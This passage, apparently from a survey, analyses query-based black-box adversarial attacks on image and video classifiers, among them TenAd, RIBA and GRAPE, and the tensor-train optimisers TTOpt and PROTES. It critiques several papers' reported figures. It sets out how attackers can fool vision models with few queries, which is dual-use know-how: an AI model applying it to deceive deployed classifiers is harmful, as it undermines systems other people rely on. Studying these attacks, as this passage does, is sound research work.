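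The attack can't introduce a colour that the picture doesn't contain, which rules out the bright dots that a one-pixel attack may produce on a dull image. Individual changes can still be large, since moving a black pixel into a white area changes the values there by 1, the maximum. Pixle therefore suits a limit on the number of changed pixels better than an L∞ bound. Pomponi and colleagues describe the overall difference as negligible to the human eye.

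### Low-rank perturbations

A more general way to use fewer parameters is to build the perturbation from outer products. The outer product of a column vector a and a row vector b is a matrix with the entry aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j, so every row is b scaled by its own factor. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so a low-rank perturbation is the sum of only a few outer products.

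Some of the patterns above have rank one in each colour channel. Square Attack's stripes are a column of ones multiplied by a row of +ε and −ε values, and a single filled square or cosine wave is also an outer product. The rank usually grows as an attack combines more of these patterns, so neither Square Attack nor SimBA keeps its perturbation low-rank.

A video clip has four indices, for height, width, colour and frame. A rank-one perturbation of a clip is

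> z(i, j, k, t) = aᵢ · bⱼ · cₖ · dₜ

A very small clip with 8 × 8 pixels, 3 colours and 4 frames has 768 values. The four lists contain 8 + 8 + 3 + 4 = 23 numbers, and a sum of r such terms needs 23r. The reduction is much greater for larger clips, because the list lengths add up instead of multiplying. But the restriction is severe: with rank one, every frame receives the same pattern, and only its strength and sign can change between frames.

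In *TenAd*, Haghjooei and Rezghi (2025) use rank-one perturbations to attack C3D, a video classifier. They report 243 parameters per clip instead of 602,112. Both counts are consistent with a clip of 16 frames, each 112 × 112 pixels in three colours. The attack uses only the classifier's top label. It measures how far the clip must move along the pattern produced by the four lists before the label changes. It then makes a small random change to each list in turn, measures the distance again, and uses the differences to adjust the lists to reduce it.

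The table gives their results on two sets of human action videos, HMDB-51 and UCF-101, in that order. Heuristic and SVA are earlier attacks that change only selected frames, while VBAD changes all of them. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the attacked frames with the originals, and identical frames score 1.

| Attack | Mean queries | Mean absolute change | SSIM | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
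| TenAd | 22.36 / 22.47 | 73.41 / 68.64 | 0.391 / 0.420 | 99.21% / 98.10% |
| Heuristic | 5,947.9 / 53,596.4 | 94.32 / 96.15 | 0.101 / 0.022 | 99.16% / 97.50% |
| SVA | 3,328.9 / 4,473.8 | 56.84 / 53.24 | 0.00017 / 0.00012 | 96.33% / 86.90% |
| VBAD | 68,584.2 / 71,480.8 | 59.59 / 56.50 | 0.000076 / 0.000052 | 95.00% / 87.00% |

The starting pattern, rather than a better search, must explain most of the fall from thousands of queries to 22. Adjusting the four lists once takes five distance measurements, each of which normally takes several label queries, so an average of 22 queries allows only one or two adjustments.

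The claim that the perturbations are imperceptible is also doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a mean change of 73.41 is more than a quarter of the range. Haghjooei and Rezghi give a second figure of 4.59, which is supposed to cover only the changed frames. But TenAd changes all 16 frames, so the two figures should be equal. Instead, the second is the first divided by 16. An SSIM of about 0.4 doesn't suggest an invisible change either, although it is the best in the table.

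They argue that norm-based measures can mislead, and give the example of adding 256 to every value of a clip, which fooled the classifier although the frames looked almost the same. In 8-bit arithmetic, adding 256 leaves every value unchanged, so the viewer may have displayed the original frames while the classifier received numbers far outside the valid range.

Gradients make it easier to test whether low-rank perturbations are strong enough. In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) examined PGD attacks on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Any matrix is a weighted sum of outer products in perpendicular directions, and the weights are its singular values. PGD often changed only some of an image's singular values noticeably, so they concluded that PGD's perturbations are approximately low-rank. This evidence is indirect because the singular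 values of an attacked image aren't those of the perturbation. Full-rank noise can also leave an image's large singular values almost unchanged.

Their own low-rank attack is a better test. It represents the perturbation in each colour channel as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one, and takes gradient steps on these two factors. With a perturbation of L2 norm 0.5 on a standard CIFAR-10 network, ordinary PGD left 1.8% of images correctly classified. Starting from random factors, the low-rank attack left 8.0% correctly classified at a tenth of full rank and 1.7% at half. It was weaker than PGD on all eight networks trained to resist attacks, by up to about six percentage points.

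Savostianova and colleagues also compared the attacks at equal nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). The low-rank attack, limited to a tenth of full rank, then beat PGD, reducing the standard network's accuracy to 0.2%. However, this norm favours the low-rank attack, because a perturbation with a tenth of the rank can have an L2 norm about three times as large at the same nuclear norm.

On CIFAR-10, a tenth of full rank means three outer products per colour, or 576 parameters instead of 3,072. Half rank saves nothing, because the factors also contain 3,072 numbers. So effective perturbations exist in fairly small low-rank families, but these experiments used gradients to find them and do not show how many queries a black-box attacker would need.

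### Low-rank distributions over perturbations

"Low-rank" can also describe the search distribution rather than the perturbation itself. Restricting the perturbation itself rules some perturbations out. For example, if every pixel of a 2 × 2 grey image changes by +ε or −ε, only 8 of the 16 possible perturbations are outer products, so an attack restricted to rank-one perturbations can never try the other 8.

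We can assign a probability to each of the 16 perturbations and store the probabilities in a 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 array, with one index for each pixel. If this array has rank one, the pixels vary independently, and four numbers describe the whole distribution. All 16 perturbations can still occur, including those that are not outer products. However, a rank-one distribution can't express a dependence between pixels, such as a tendency for all four to change in the same direction. A rank-two array can express this by giving half the probability to "all up" and half to "all down". The tensor-train format can compress such an array when it has hundreds of indices.

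### Learning where to sample on a coarse grid

RIBA uses a search distribution in which every value varies independently, and on ImageNet it also uses a coarse grid. Krone and colleagues took its two components, an actor and a critic, from reinforcement learning. The actor is the search distribution, and the critic is a small network with one hidden layer of six units, which predicts the loss.

The attack first tries five random perturbations to give the critic some data. It then samples a perturbation from the actor and queries the target model. If the label changes, the attack stops. Otherwise it adds the result to its records, trains the critic on them, and shifts the actor towards perturbations that the critic scores highly. An extra term in the actor's objective rewards a wide spread, so the attack keeps exploring. RIBA never rejects a sample, because even a poor one helps to train the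 critic.

The critic learns to predict the margin between the logarithms of the scores for the strongest wrong class and the true class. In a test on 200 CIFAR-10 images, removing the logarithm raised the mean number of queries from 107 to 579. This fits the earlier point that raw probabilities are nearly flat where a model is confident.

On ImageNet, RIBA still searches only 3,072 values, because it generates a 32 × 32 colour perturbation and scales it up to the image size. For Inception v3, which has larger inputs, Krone and colleagues found that repeating the perturbation to 64 × 64 before scaling it works better. They say they use the small grid to save computing time. The grid also removes fine detail from the perturbation, as in Bandits.

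They compared RIBA with SimBA and Square Attack on three networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The L∞ bound was 8/255 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for the two ImageNet networks. They used 1,000 images for each ImageNet network. Query counts include only successful attacks.

| Network | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
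| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA has a clear advantage only on ResNet-18, the network on which Krone and colleagues tuned its settings. On Inception v3, Square Attack's median query count is less than half of RIBA's, but RIBA uses fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images, with a mean of 2,069 compared with 2,779 for Square Attack.

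ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches instead of sliding small filters over it. On this network, RIBA's median is 22.5% lower than Square Attack's, as Krone and colleagues report in their abstract, but its mean is 52% higher. RIBA is therefore faster on a typical image but much slower on some others, so its advantage on difficult images doesn't seem to extend to ViT-B/16.

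Krone and colleagues suspect that Square Attack's stripes are less effective on transformers, since its designers chose them for convolutional networks. The medians fit this explanation, since Square Attack's rises from 31 on Inception v3 to 102 on ViT-B/16, while RIBA's rises only from 66 to 79. Running Square Attack on the transformer with a different starting pattern would test the explanation directly. SimBA did poorly partly because it is designed to limit the L2 norm, whereas the test used an L∞ bound.

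RIBA can also submit several perturbations at once, which helps if the service limits the number of calls but accepts many images in each. With eight images per call, the average attack on CIFAR-10 took 24 calls instead of 107. It used about 192 images in total, so an attacker charged per image would pay more.

### Modelling the loss over all pixels

Bayesian optimisation can keep all the pixel values and try to learn more from each query. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the loss of untried perturbations and the gradient, with an uncertainty for each estimate.

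*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses these estimates in two stages. The attack first makes five queries with perturbations chosen to reduce uncertainty about the gradient as much as possible. It then takes up to 30 steps, with one query after each, and stops early if the model predicts little further progress. It keeps steps that raise the loss and uses them to update the model.

At each step, GRAPE picks the direction with the largest expected decrease in loss, assuming the loss decreases at all. An earlier method, MPD, picks the direction most likely to lower the loss. Suwandi and Yin illustrate the difference with two directions, one with an estimated slope of −2 and an uncertainty of 1, the other with a slope of −0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Both have a 97.7% chance of lowering the loss, so MPD ranks them equally. GRAPE scores them at about 2.05 and 0.21.

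This score does not account for how likely a direction is to lower the loss. A direction with an estimated slope of 0 and an uncertainty of 3 would score 2.39, higher than both, although it is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. Suwandi and Yin regard this preference for uncertain directions as useful exploration.

GRAPE needed an average of 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10. The next best method, NeST-BO, needed 719 and 1,123, and MPD needed 827 and 1,338. A version of GRAPE that chose its exploratory queries at random needed 371 on MNIST, so most of the improvement over MPD there comes from the second stage. But GRAPE moves ten times as far per step as MPD in these tests. Since strong L∞ perturbations usually lie at the edge of the allowed range, the longer steps could account for much of the gain.

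At least one baseline figure looks wrong. For random search on MNIST, the reported mean is 1,971 queries and the standard deviation is 498, with a budget of 2,000. If no run can exceed 2,000 queries, the standard deviation can be at most about 250 with that mean.

The bounds in these tests were also very loose, at 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Suwandi and Yin count 1,024 values for a CIFAR-10 image, one per pixel instead of three. They don't compare GRAPE with Square Attack or SimBA. In tests by Krone and colleagues on another ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a bound six times tighter, Square Attack averaged 147 queries and RIBA averaged 107.

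## The tensor-train format

Suppose an attack may change d pixels and has N options for each one, such as lowering its value by ε, keeping it, or raising it by ε. Each combination of options produces one perturbed image, and the target model returns one score for it. The scores form a tensor, an array that can have any number of indices. This tensor has one index per pixel and N^d entries. The attacker wants an entry that is as small as possible, and each query reads one entry.

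Chertkov and Oseledets allow three options for each of 5,000 pixels. The resulting tensor has 3^5,000 entries, a number with 2,386 digits, so no computer could store them individually. The tensor-train (TT) format can describe a tensor of this size with a few hundred thousand numbers, but only if the tensor has a suitable structure.

### Cores and ranks

Oseledets (2011), in *Tensor-Train Decomposition*, writes each entry as a product of small matrices:

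> Y[n₁, n₂, …, n_d] = G₁(n₁) · G₂(n₂) · … · G_d(n_d)

Here nₖ is the option chosen for pixel k. Each pixel has one matrix per option, and these matrices together form the pixel's TT-core, an array with three indices. The first pixel's matrices have a single row and the last pixel's have a single column, so the product is a single number. Each pixel's matrices have as many columns as the next pixel's have rows, and these shared sizes are the TT-ranks. The name "tensor train" comes from a diagram in which the cores look like carriages and the shared indices like the links between them. Physicists call the same format a matrix product state.

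A small example has three pixels, each of which contributes a number that depends only on its own option.

| Option | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| keep | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| raise | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The tensor has 27 entries, each equal to a₁ + a₂ + a₃. The following cores produce it, with semicolons separating the rows of a matrix:

> G₁ = [a₁, 1]  G₂ = [1, 0; a₂, 1]  G₃ = [1; a₃]

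Multiplying G₁ by G₂ gives [a₁ × 1 + 1 × a₂, a₁ × 0 + 1 × 1], which is [a₁ + a₂, 1]. Multiplying this row by G₃ gives a₁ + a₂ + a₃. For "raise, lower, keep", the row is [2, 1] after the first pixel and [5, 1] after the second, and the entry is 5.

The row contains the running total and a 1, which lets the next core add its pixel's contribution. Each extra pixel adds another middle core of the same kind, so a sum of 5,000 single-pixel effects still has TT-rank 2.

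For a product p₁ × p₂ × p₃, every matrix is a single number, so all the TT-ranks are 1. A distribution whose pixels vary independently has this form. With rank r, multiplying the matrices from left to right gives a row of r numbers at each step, and the earlier pixels can affect the later ones only through those r numbers.

The smallest possible rank at each link is the rank of a matrix called an unfolding. Its rows are the combinations of options for the pixels before the link, and its columns are the combinations for the pixels after it. Oseledets proved that a single train can reach the smallest rank at all links simultaneously. In the example, the row for "keep" at pixel 1 equals the row for "lower" plus 1 in every column, and the row for "raise" equals it plus 2. All three rows are therefore combinations of the "lower" row and a row of ones, so the rank is 2.

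Interactions between pixels raise the rank. Suppose each pair of pixels also contributes a number from one pixel times a number from the other, with a separate weight for each pair. After k pixels, the row must contain a 1, the running total and a number for each of those k pixels, because later pixels will combine these numbers in different proportions. The same argument works from the other end of the train, so the rank is at most 2 + min(k, d − k). Oseledets tested random weights with 19 indices and found a largest rank of 11, as this formula predicts. With 5,000 pixels, the limit is 2,502 in the middle of the train. If all the weights are equal, a rank of 3 is enough, because the row needs only a 1, the sum of the earlier pixels' numbers and the running total.

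### How much a train stores

Chertkov and Oseledets use rank 5 for their search distribution over 5,000 pixels. The first and last cores contain 3 × 5 = 15 numbers each, and each of the 4,998 middle cores contains 5 × 3 × 5 = 75. The total is 374,880 numbers, or about 1.5 megabytes at four bytes each. Storage grows linearly with the number of pixels and quadratically with the rank.

For 5,000 variables, CMA-ES would need a covariance matrix with about 12.5 million distinct entries, 33 times as many as the rank-5 tensor train. But the matrix has a separate entry for every pair of pixels, while the train represents all the dependence between pixels with five numbers per link.

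The canonical format, an older alternative, represents a tensor as a sum of r products like the one TenAd uses for its video perturbations. It needs fewer numbers than a train of the same rank, but Oseledets points out that finding the smallest number of terms is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A best approximation with a fixed number of terms may not exist. TT-ranks can be found with standard matrix calculations and never exceed the number of canonical terms. They can be much smaller, as in the test with 19 indices, which started from 171 canonical terms.

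### Reading, summing and sampling

Reading an entry means multiplying a row by a matrix once for each pixel after the first. Each step takes about r² multiplications, or about 125,000 in total for the rank-5 train. The result can be too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. For example, if the cores contain random numbers between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the row by about 2.5 on average, so the result after 5,000 pixels is near 10 to the power 1,990. Double-precision numbers only go up to about 10 to the power 308, so software has to rescale the row along the way.

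Summing over all the options of a pixel also takes little computation. Each entry contains exactly one of that pixel's matrices as a factor, so the matrices can be added first and their sum used in the product. Doing this for every pixel gives the sum of all 3 to the power 5,000 entries in about half a million arithmetic operations.

These sums make random sampling possible. In *Approximation and sampling of multivariate probability distributions in the tensor train decomposition* (2018), Dolgov, Anaya-Izquierdo and colleagues draw one variable at a time, each from its probabilities given the values already drawn. They find those probabilities by summing over the variables not yet drawn.

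The tensor from the example can serve as a search distribution if the probability of each combination is proportional to its entry. Drawing a sample then works as follows:

1. Prepare the sums from right to left. Adding the three versions of G₃ gives [3; 2]. Adding the three versions of G₂ gives [3, 0; 4, 3], and multiplying this by [3; 2] gives [9; 18].
2. For pixel 1, multiply [a₁, 1] by [9; 18]. The weights for "lower", "keep" and "raise" are 18, 27 and 36, which add up to 81, the sum of all 27 entries. The probabilities are 22%, 33% and 44%. Suppose the draw gives "raise".
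3. For pixel 2, start from the row [2, 1], multiply it by G₂ and then by [3; 2]. The weights are 17, 11 and 8, so the probabilities are 47%, 31% and 22%. Suppose the draw gives "lower".
4. For pixel 3, multiply the row [5, 1] by G₃. The weights are 6, 5 and 6. Suppose the draw gives "keep", which has a probability of 5/17.

The probability of the whole combination is 36/81 × 17/36 × 5/17 = 5/81, which is its entry divided by the sum of all entries. If pixel 1 had been "lower", the probabilities for pixel 2 would have been 61%, 28% and 11%. In a rank-one train, the probabilities for pixel 2 would be the same for any result at pixel 1.

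One sample from the 5,000-pixel train takes about 200,000 basic operations, plus the work of making the random draws, according to the complexity formula in *PROTES* (Batsheva, Chertkov and colleagues, 2023). The attacker's computer does all of this without querying the target model.

Probabilities can't be negative, but a tensor train that approximates a distribution may have some negative entries, so Dolgov and colleagues take absolute values during sampling. Cores that contain only non-negative numbers avoid the problem.

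### Building a train from a tensor

If the whole tensor fits in memory, TT-SVD can convert it into a train. It unfolds the tensor into a matrix with the options of pixel 1 as rows and all combinations of the other pixels' options as columns. It applies the singular value decomposition to this matrix and keeps only the outer products with the largest singular values. The column vectors become the first core. The rest forms a smaller tensor, and the method repeats these steps on it for pixel 2, and so on.

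Oseledets proved that the total error of TT-SVD is at most the square root of the sum of the squared errors from truncating each unfolding separately to its chosen rank. It is also at most √(d − 1) times the smallest error that any train with the same ranks could achieve, a factor of about 71 for 5,000 pixels. But TT-SVD has to read every entry of the tensor, so it can't handle the scores of an attack with thousands of pixels.

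TT-cross reads only selected entries. It can do this because r suitable rows and r suitable columns determine a whole matrix of rank r. The multiplication table, for example, has rank 1, so 6 × 8 can be computed from just the row for 2 and the column for 3, by multiplying 16 (from the row) by 18 (from the column) and dividing by 6, the entry where they cross. For higher ranks, the inverse of the r × r matrix at the crossing replaces the division. TT-cross searches for rows and columns that give this matrix a large determinant, going back and forth along the train to improve the choice.

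Dolgov and colleagues put the number of evaluations on the order of dNr². For d = 5,000 pixels, N = 3 options and rank r = 5, that is 375,000 queries, over 37 times the budget of 10,000. Even rank 2 would take about 60,000. The budget is therefore too small for an attacker to convert the scores into an accurate train and then look for its smallest entry. TTOpt uses this kind of row and column selection only to find promising entries, while PROTES uses a train to store a search distribution instead of the scores.

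TT-cross can also miss the important part of a tensor. Dolgov and colleagues warn that starting from uniformly random points gives a poor approximation if the function is large only in a tiny part of its domain. They recommend a finer grid and several passes in this case. An attack could have the same problem if only a tiny share of the allowed perturbations changes the label.

Another option is to fit the cores to entries that are already known. *Parallelized Tensor Train Learning of Polynomial Classifiers* (2016) does this for classifiers by adjusting one core at a time with the others fixed. Each adjustment is fairly easy because the output depends linearly on the numbers in any one core. Higher ranks fit the data better but increase the risk of overfitting. That risk would be severe in an attack, which would have to fit 374,880 numbers to 10,000 scores.

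### The order of the pixels

The order of the pixels in a tensor train can greatly change the ranks. Suppose there are ten pairs of pixels and each pixel can go up or down. The two pixels in a pair always move together, and the pairs are independent. If partners are next to each other in the train, no rank is higher than 2. If one pixel from each pair comes first and all their partners follow, the rank in the middle is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because each possible combination of the first ten pixels fixes a different combination of the last ten.

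Ong, Ng and Kuo write in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Transformed Input based on Robust Tensor Network Decomposition* that variables in a train interact directly only with a few neighbours. In an image, each pixel has neighbours in two directions. If a 224 × 224 image goes into the train row by row, two pixels that touch vertically are 224 positions apart. If the scores consisted of single-pixel effects and pair effects between touching pixels, the row vector carried along the train would need up to 226 numbers: a 1, the running total and one number for each of the last 224 pixels.

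Reordering the pixels can't remove this difficulty. Halfway along the train, any order divides the image into two equal sets of pixels, with at least 224 pairs of adjacent pixels split between them.

A search distribution can be even harder to store. If each pixel tends to move in the same direction as its neighbours, the probability of a perturbation is a product of one factor per pair of neighbouring pixels. The row vector may then need a separate number for every combination of the last 224 pixels, which is 2²²⁴ numbers with two options per pixel. A low-rank train can only approximate such a distribution.

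Chertkov and Oseledets arrange their 5,000 pixels from the most to the least important, so pixels that are next to each other in the train can be far apart in the image. They don't test other orders. The order matters only when pixels interact, because if the scores are a sum of single-pixel effects, the rank is 2 in any order.

### Whether classifier scores have low rank

The linear model suggests that the ranks could be low. If the perturbation is small enough for a logit to be nearly linear in the pixel values, the tensor of logits has a TT-rank close to 2. Turning logits into probabilities raises the rank, but perhaps not by much. In a two-class classifier, the probability is a smooth curve applied to the difference between two logits, which is again a sum of single-pixel effects. A polynomial of degree p in such a sum has a TT-rank of at most p + 1, because the row only has to hold the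 powers of the running total from 0 to p. A moderate degree would be enough to approximate the curve if the logits don't vary too widely.

But neural networks are not linear, and larger perturbations make interactions between pixels matter more. If all pairs of 5,000 pixels interacted with unrelated weights, an exact tensor train could need about 31 billion numbers. The ranks may be higher still for a label-only attack, where each entry records only whether the label has changed. Dolgov and colleagues note that the storage for such a yes-or-no function can grow exponentially with the number of variables, unless its boundary is aligned with the coordinate axes.

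The closest experimental evidence comes from *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability* (2025) by Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García. They built tensor trains by querying neural networks, without looking at the weights, and reported promising results for classifiers of MNIST digits, simple patterns of bars and stripes, and speech. They found that the method works better for neural networks when it starts from training examples instead of random points, because the networks' outputs are often flat almost everywhere, with narrow peaks.

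This is only weak evidence that ranks would be low in an attack, because a train built around training examples is meant to be accurate on similar inputs, while an attacker looks for unusual inputs on which the network fails. The method also needs too many queries to attack a large image. With ten starting examples and three options, it makes up to 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 queries per pixel, or about 1.5 million for 5,000 pixels.

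Some classifiers have low rank by design. *Machine learning with tree tensor networks, CP rank constraints, and tensor dropout* (2023), for example, describes an image classifier built from low-rank tensors arranged in a tree. Such models can classify images, but their success doesn't show that the scores of ordinary networks have low rank. No one seems to have published measurements of the TT-ranks of a large ImageNet classifier's scores, and Chertkov and Oseledets report none for the networks they attack.

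A search distribution can have low rank even if the scores don't. A distribution that always produces the same perturbation has rank 1, and a mixture of five perturbations has a rank of at most 5. A rank-5 train can therefore represent a distribution concentrated on any successful perturbation. The ranks of the scores may still affect how many queries an optimiser needs to find such a perturbation, because a low-rank distribution can capture only some of the interactions between pixels during the search.

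## Optimisation with tensor trains

An attacker needs only one entry of the score tensor that is low enough to change the label, not an accurate copy of the whole tensor. Three optimisers use tensor trains to look for such entries. Optima-TT searches a train that already approximates the tensor. TTOpt uses the mathematics behind TT-cross to decide which entries to query. PROTES stores a search distribution as a train and samples candidate entries from it.

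### Searching a finished train

Chertkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Functions Given in the Tensor Train Format*, look for the largest and smallest entries of a train that someone has already built. Their method, Optima-TT, adapts the sampling procedure that draws one variable at a time. It squares the entries so that none is negative and treats the squares as unnormalised probabilities. The most probable combination of options is then the entry with the largest absolute value. Instead of drawing options at random, Optima-TT keeps the K most probable ones:

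1. For each option of variable 1, add up the squares of all entries that contain it. Keep the K options with the largest sums.
2. Combine each kept option with every option of variable 2, compute the new sums, and again keep the best K.
3. Continue to the last variable and return the best complete combination.

The sums need little computation because the method first rewrites the cores so that each sum equals the squared length of a single row vector. To find the other extreme, Optima-TT subtracts the entry it has found from every entry in the tensor and searches again, since the entry furthest from the maximum is the minimum, and vice versa.

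With K = 1 the search can fail even on a small matrix. Suppose the rows are (3, 3) and (4, 0). The squares add up to 18 in the first row and 16 in the second, so the method keeps the first row and returns 3, although the largest entry is 4. With K = 2 it keeps both rows and finds the 4.

With K = 1 and d variables that each have N options, the square of the entry found is, in the worst case, smaller than the largest square by a factor of N^(d−1). For 5,000 pixels with three options each, that factor is 3^4,999, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A larger K barely improves it. Practical results are far better. On 10,000 random tensors with six indices, K = 1 usually came close to the maximum, and K = 10 was accurate enough.

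Chertkov and colleagues also tested five functions of 100 variables, with 1,024 grid points per variable. The errors were at most 3 × 10⁻¹³ after about 40 seconds on a laptop. But they built the functions' tensor trains from known formulas, with ranks of 1 to 3, so the test involved no approximation.

Building the approximation is the bottleneck in an attack, because TT-cross needs far more queries than the budget allows. A rough tensor train can be built from fewer queries, but a search for its smallest entry tends to find entries where the train underestimates the score, so the attacker would still have to check each result on the target model.

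### Choosing which entries to query

*TTOpt* (Sozykin, Chertkov and colleagues, 2022) searches without first building an accurate train. It relies on a property of the submatrix of maximal volume, which is the R × R submatrix whose determinant has the largest absolute value. The largest entry of this submatrix, ignoring signs, is at least 1/R² times the largest entry of the whole matrix. The maxvol algorithm looks for such a submatrix by swapping rows as long as the volume grows.

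For a matrix, TTOpt works as follows:

1. Pick R columns at random and query all their entries.
2. Use maxvol to select R rows within these columns.
3. Query these R rows in full and use maxvol to select R columns within them.
4. Repeat with the new columns, and return the largest entry from all the selected submatrices.

In a tensor with many variables, a full row would contain one entry for every combination of the remaining variables, which is too many to query. TTOpt therefore selects R options of variable 1 and combines each of them with all N options of variable 2. It queries these R × N partial combinations with only R random settings of the remaining variables, uses maxvol to reduce them to R, and moves on to variable 3. After reaching the last variable, it works back to the first. It repeats these sweeps until the selection stops changing or the budget runs out.

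Maxvol favours entries with large absolute values, whereas an attacker wants a small score. At each step, TTOpt therefore replaces the objective f(x) with

> g(x) = π/2 − arctan(f(x) − f_min)

where f_min is the lowest value found so far. A combination that equals the current best gets π/2, or about 1.57. Worse combinations get smaller values, down to almost 0, and a new best gets more than 1.57. All values are positive, so the largest absolute value of g marks the minimum of f.

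This transformation is better suited to objectives with a wide range than to class scores. If f lies between 0 and 1, the largest value of g is at most twice the smallest. The matrix guarantee is then uninformative, because even with R = 2 it only ensures an entry within a factor of four of the largest. Rescaling the scores would increase the contrast. For tensors with more than two indices, Sozykin and colleagues guarantee only that the best value never gets worse.

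One sweep evaluates about d × N × R² entries. With 5,000 pixels and three options for each, a sweep takes 15,000 queries even at rank 1, more than a budget of 10,000 allows. At rank 1, the submatrix is a single entry, and the method reduces to changing one pixel at a time and keeping the best option.

TTOpt had the smallest average error of seven gradient-free methods on seven of ten standard test functions, each with 10 variables, using 100,000 queries per run. However, not all the baseline figures are credible. The error given for CMA-ES on the Ackley function is 5.1 × 10²⁸⁷, but that function never exceeds about 23.

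For large grids, TTOpt splits each variable into several smaller ones, so a variable with 2²⁵ grid points becomes 25 variables with two values each. Using this grid, Sozykin and colleagues ran TTOpt on the Ackley function with 10, 50, 100 and 500 variables and got an error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ in every case. On the function's usual domain, this is the error of the grid point closest to the minimum, so TTOpt found the best point on the grid.

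That result is weak evidence of how TTOpt performs when variables interact. In the Ackley function, the best value of each variable is 0 whatever the others are, so a search that changes one variable at a time can find the minimum. TTOpt also had 10,000 queries per variable, or five million for the largest version of the function.

### Sampling from a tensor train

PROTES, short for "probabilistic optimisation with tensor sampling", doesn't approximate the objective. Batsheva and colleagues give every combination of options a probability, store these probabilities in a tensor train, and change the train until it mostly produces good combinations. The cores start as random numbers between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps:

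1. Sample K combinations from the train.
2. Query the objective for each one.
3. Keep the k combinations with the lowest values.
4. Change the cores so that the kept combinations become more probable.

The standard settings are K = 100, k = 10 and rank 5, so 10,000 queries allow 100 rounds.

PROTES is gradient-free in the sense that it doesn't use gradients of the target model. The gradients in step 4 are of the search distribution. The attacker has all the cores, so they can calculate exactly how changing any number in them would affect the probability of a kept combination. The target model provides only the scores in step 2, which PROTES uses only to decide which combinations to keep.

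PROTES raises the log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities of the kept combinations. It normally takes one gradient step per round, using Adam (the update rule that ZOO also uses) with a learning rate of 0.05. Over many rounds, the probability should concentrate on one or a few combinations.

Because only the ranking matters, PROTES ignores how much better one kept candidate is than another.

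### One round with two pixels

Suppose an attack can lower or raise each of two pixels. The search distribution is a rank-2 train with these cores:

> G₁(lower) = [0.8, 0.4]  G₁(raise) = [0.4, 0.8]
>
> G₂(lower) = [0.8; 0.4]  G₂(raise) = [0.4; 0.8]

The entry for "lower, lower" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80, and "raise, raise" has the same entry. The two mixed combinations each have an entry of 0.64. Dividing each entry by the sum of all four, 2.88, gives the probabilities in the table.

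| Combination | Probability before | Score of the true class | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower, lower | 27.8% | 0.70 | 30.7% |
| lower, raise | 22.2% | 0.90 | 19.3% |
| raise, lower | 22.2% | not queried | 19.3% |
| raise, raise | 27.8% | 0.40 | 30.7% |

PROTES samples three combinations, say "lower, lower", "lower, raise" and "raise, raise", and queries their scores. With k = 2, it keeps "raise, raise" and "lower, lower".

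The next step is to find how the log-likelihood changes with the two numbers in G₁(lower). One kept combination uses this matrix, and its entry is 0.80, so it contributes G₂(lower) / 0.80, or [1, 0.5]. Probabilities must add up to 1, so each entry is divided by the sum of all entries, 2.88. This subtracts 2 × [1.2, 1.2] / 2.88, or about [0.83, 0.83], from the gradient, where 2 is the number of kept combinations and 1.2 is the sum of each row of the second core. The gradient is therefore about [0.17, −0.33].

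A plain gradient step of size 0.3 changes G₁(lower) from [0.8, 0.4] to [0.85, 0.30]. By symmetry, G₁(raise) becomes [0.30, 0.85], and the second core changes in the same way. The entries become 0.8125 for the two kept combinations and 0.51 for the mixed ones.

After one round, the train is more likely to move both pixels in the same direction. It is also less likely to choose "raise, lower", even though that combination was not queried. In a rank-1 train that started with equal probabilities, raising and lowering would remain equally likely for each pixel, because each option occurs once per pixel in the two kept combinations.

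### The connection with REINFORCE

Batsheva and colleagues call PROTES an empirical method but connect it to REINFORCE, a gradient estimator from reinforcement learning that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Let p(x) be the probability of combination x, and let F(x) be a reward that is high when the objective f(x) is low. The goal is to choose the cores that maximise the average reward, Σ p(x)F(x).

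The reward of a given combination doesn't depend on the cores, so the gradient of the average is Σ F(x)∇p(x). Since ∇p(x) = p(x)∇log p(x), this equals

> Σ p(x) F(x) ∇log p(x)

This is again an average over the search distribution, so the attacker can estimate it from K samples:

> (1/K) Σ F(xᵢ) ∇log p(xᵢ)

The target model's gradient doesn't appear because F is used only as a weight. The NES estimate follows from the same identity, with a Gaussian distribution instead of a tensor train.

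For the reward, Batsheva and colleagues use a smooth step known in physics as the Fermi–Dirac function:

> F(x) = 1 / (exp((f(x) − y_min − E)/T) + 1)

Here y_min is the lowest value of the objective, or an estimate of it, E is a small margin, and T sets how sharply the reward falls. As T approaches 0, the reward becomes 1 for values within E of the minimum and 0 for all others. Instead of using a fixed margin, PROTES gives a reward of 1 to the k best samples. The gradient estimate then becomes the sum of ∇log p over these samples, which is the PROTES update, apart from a factor of 1/K that only changes the step size.

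Because PROTES selects a fixed number of samples instead of using a fixed margin, it no longer follows the gradient of a single average reward. In every round, it counts ten of the hundred samples as successes, even if all hundred are poor.

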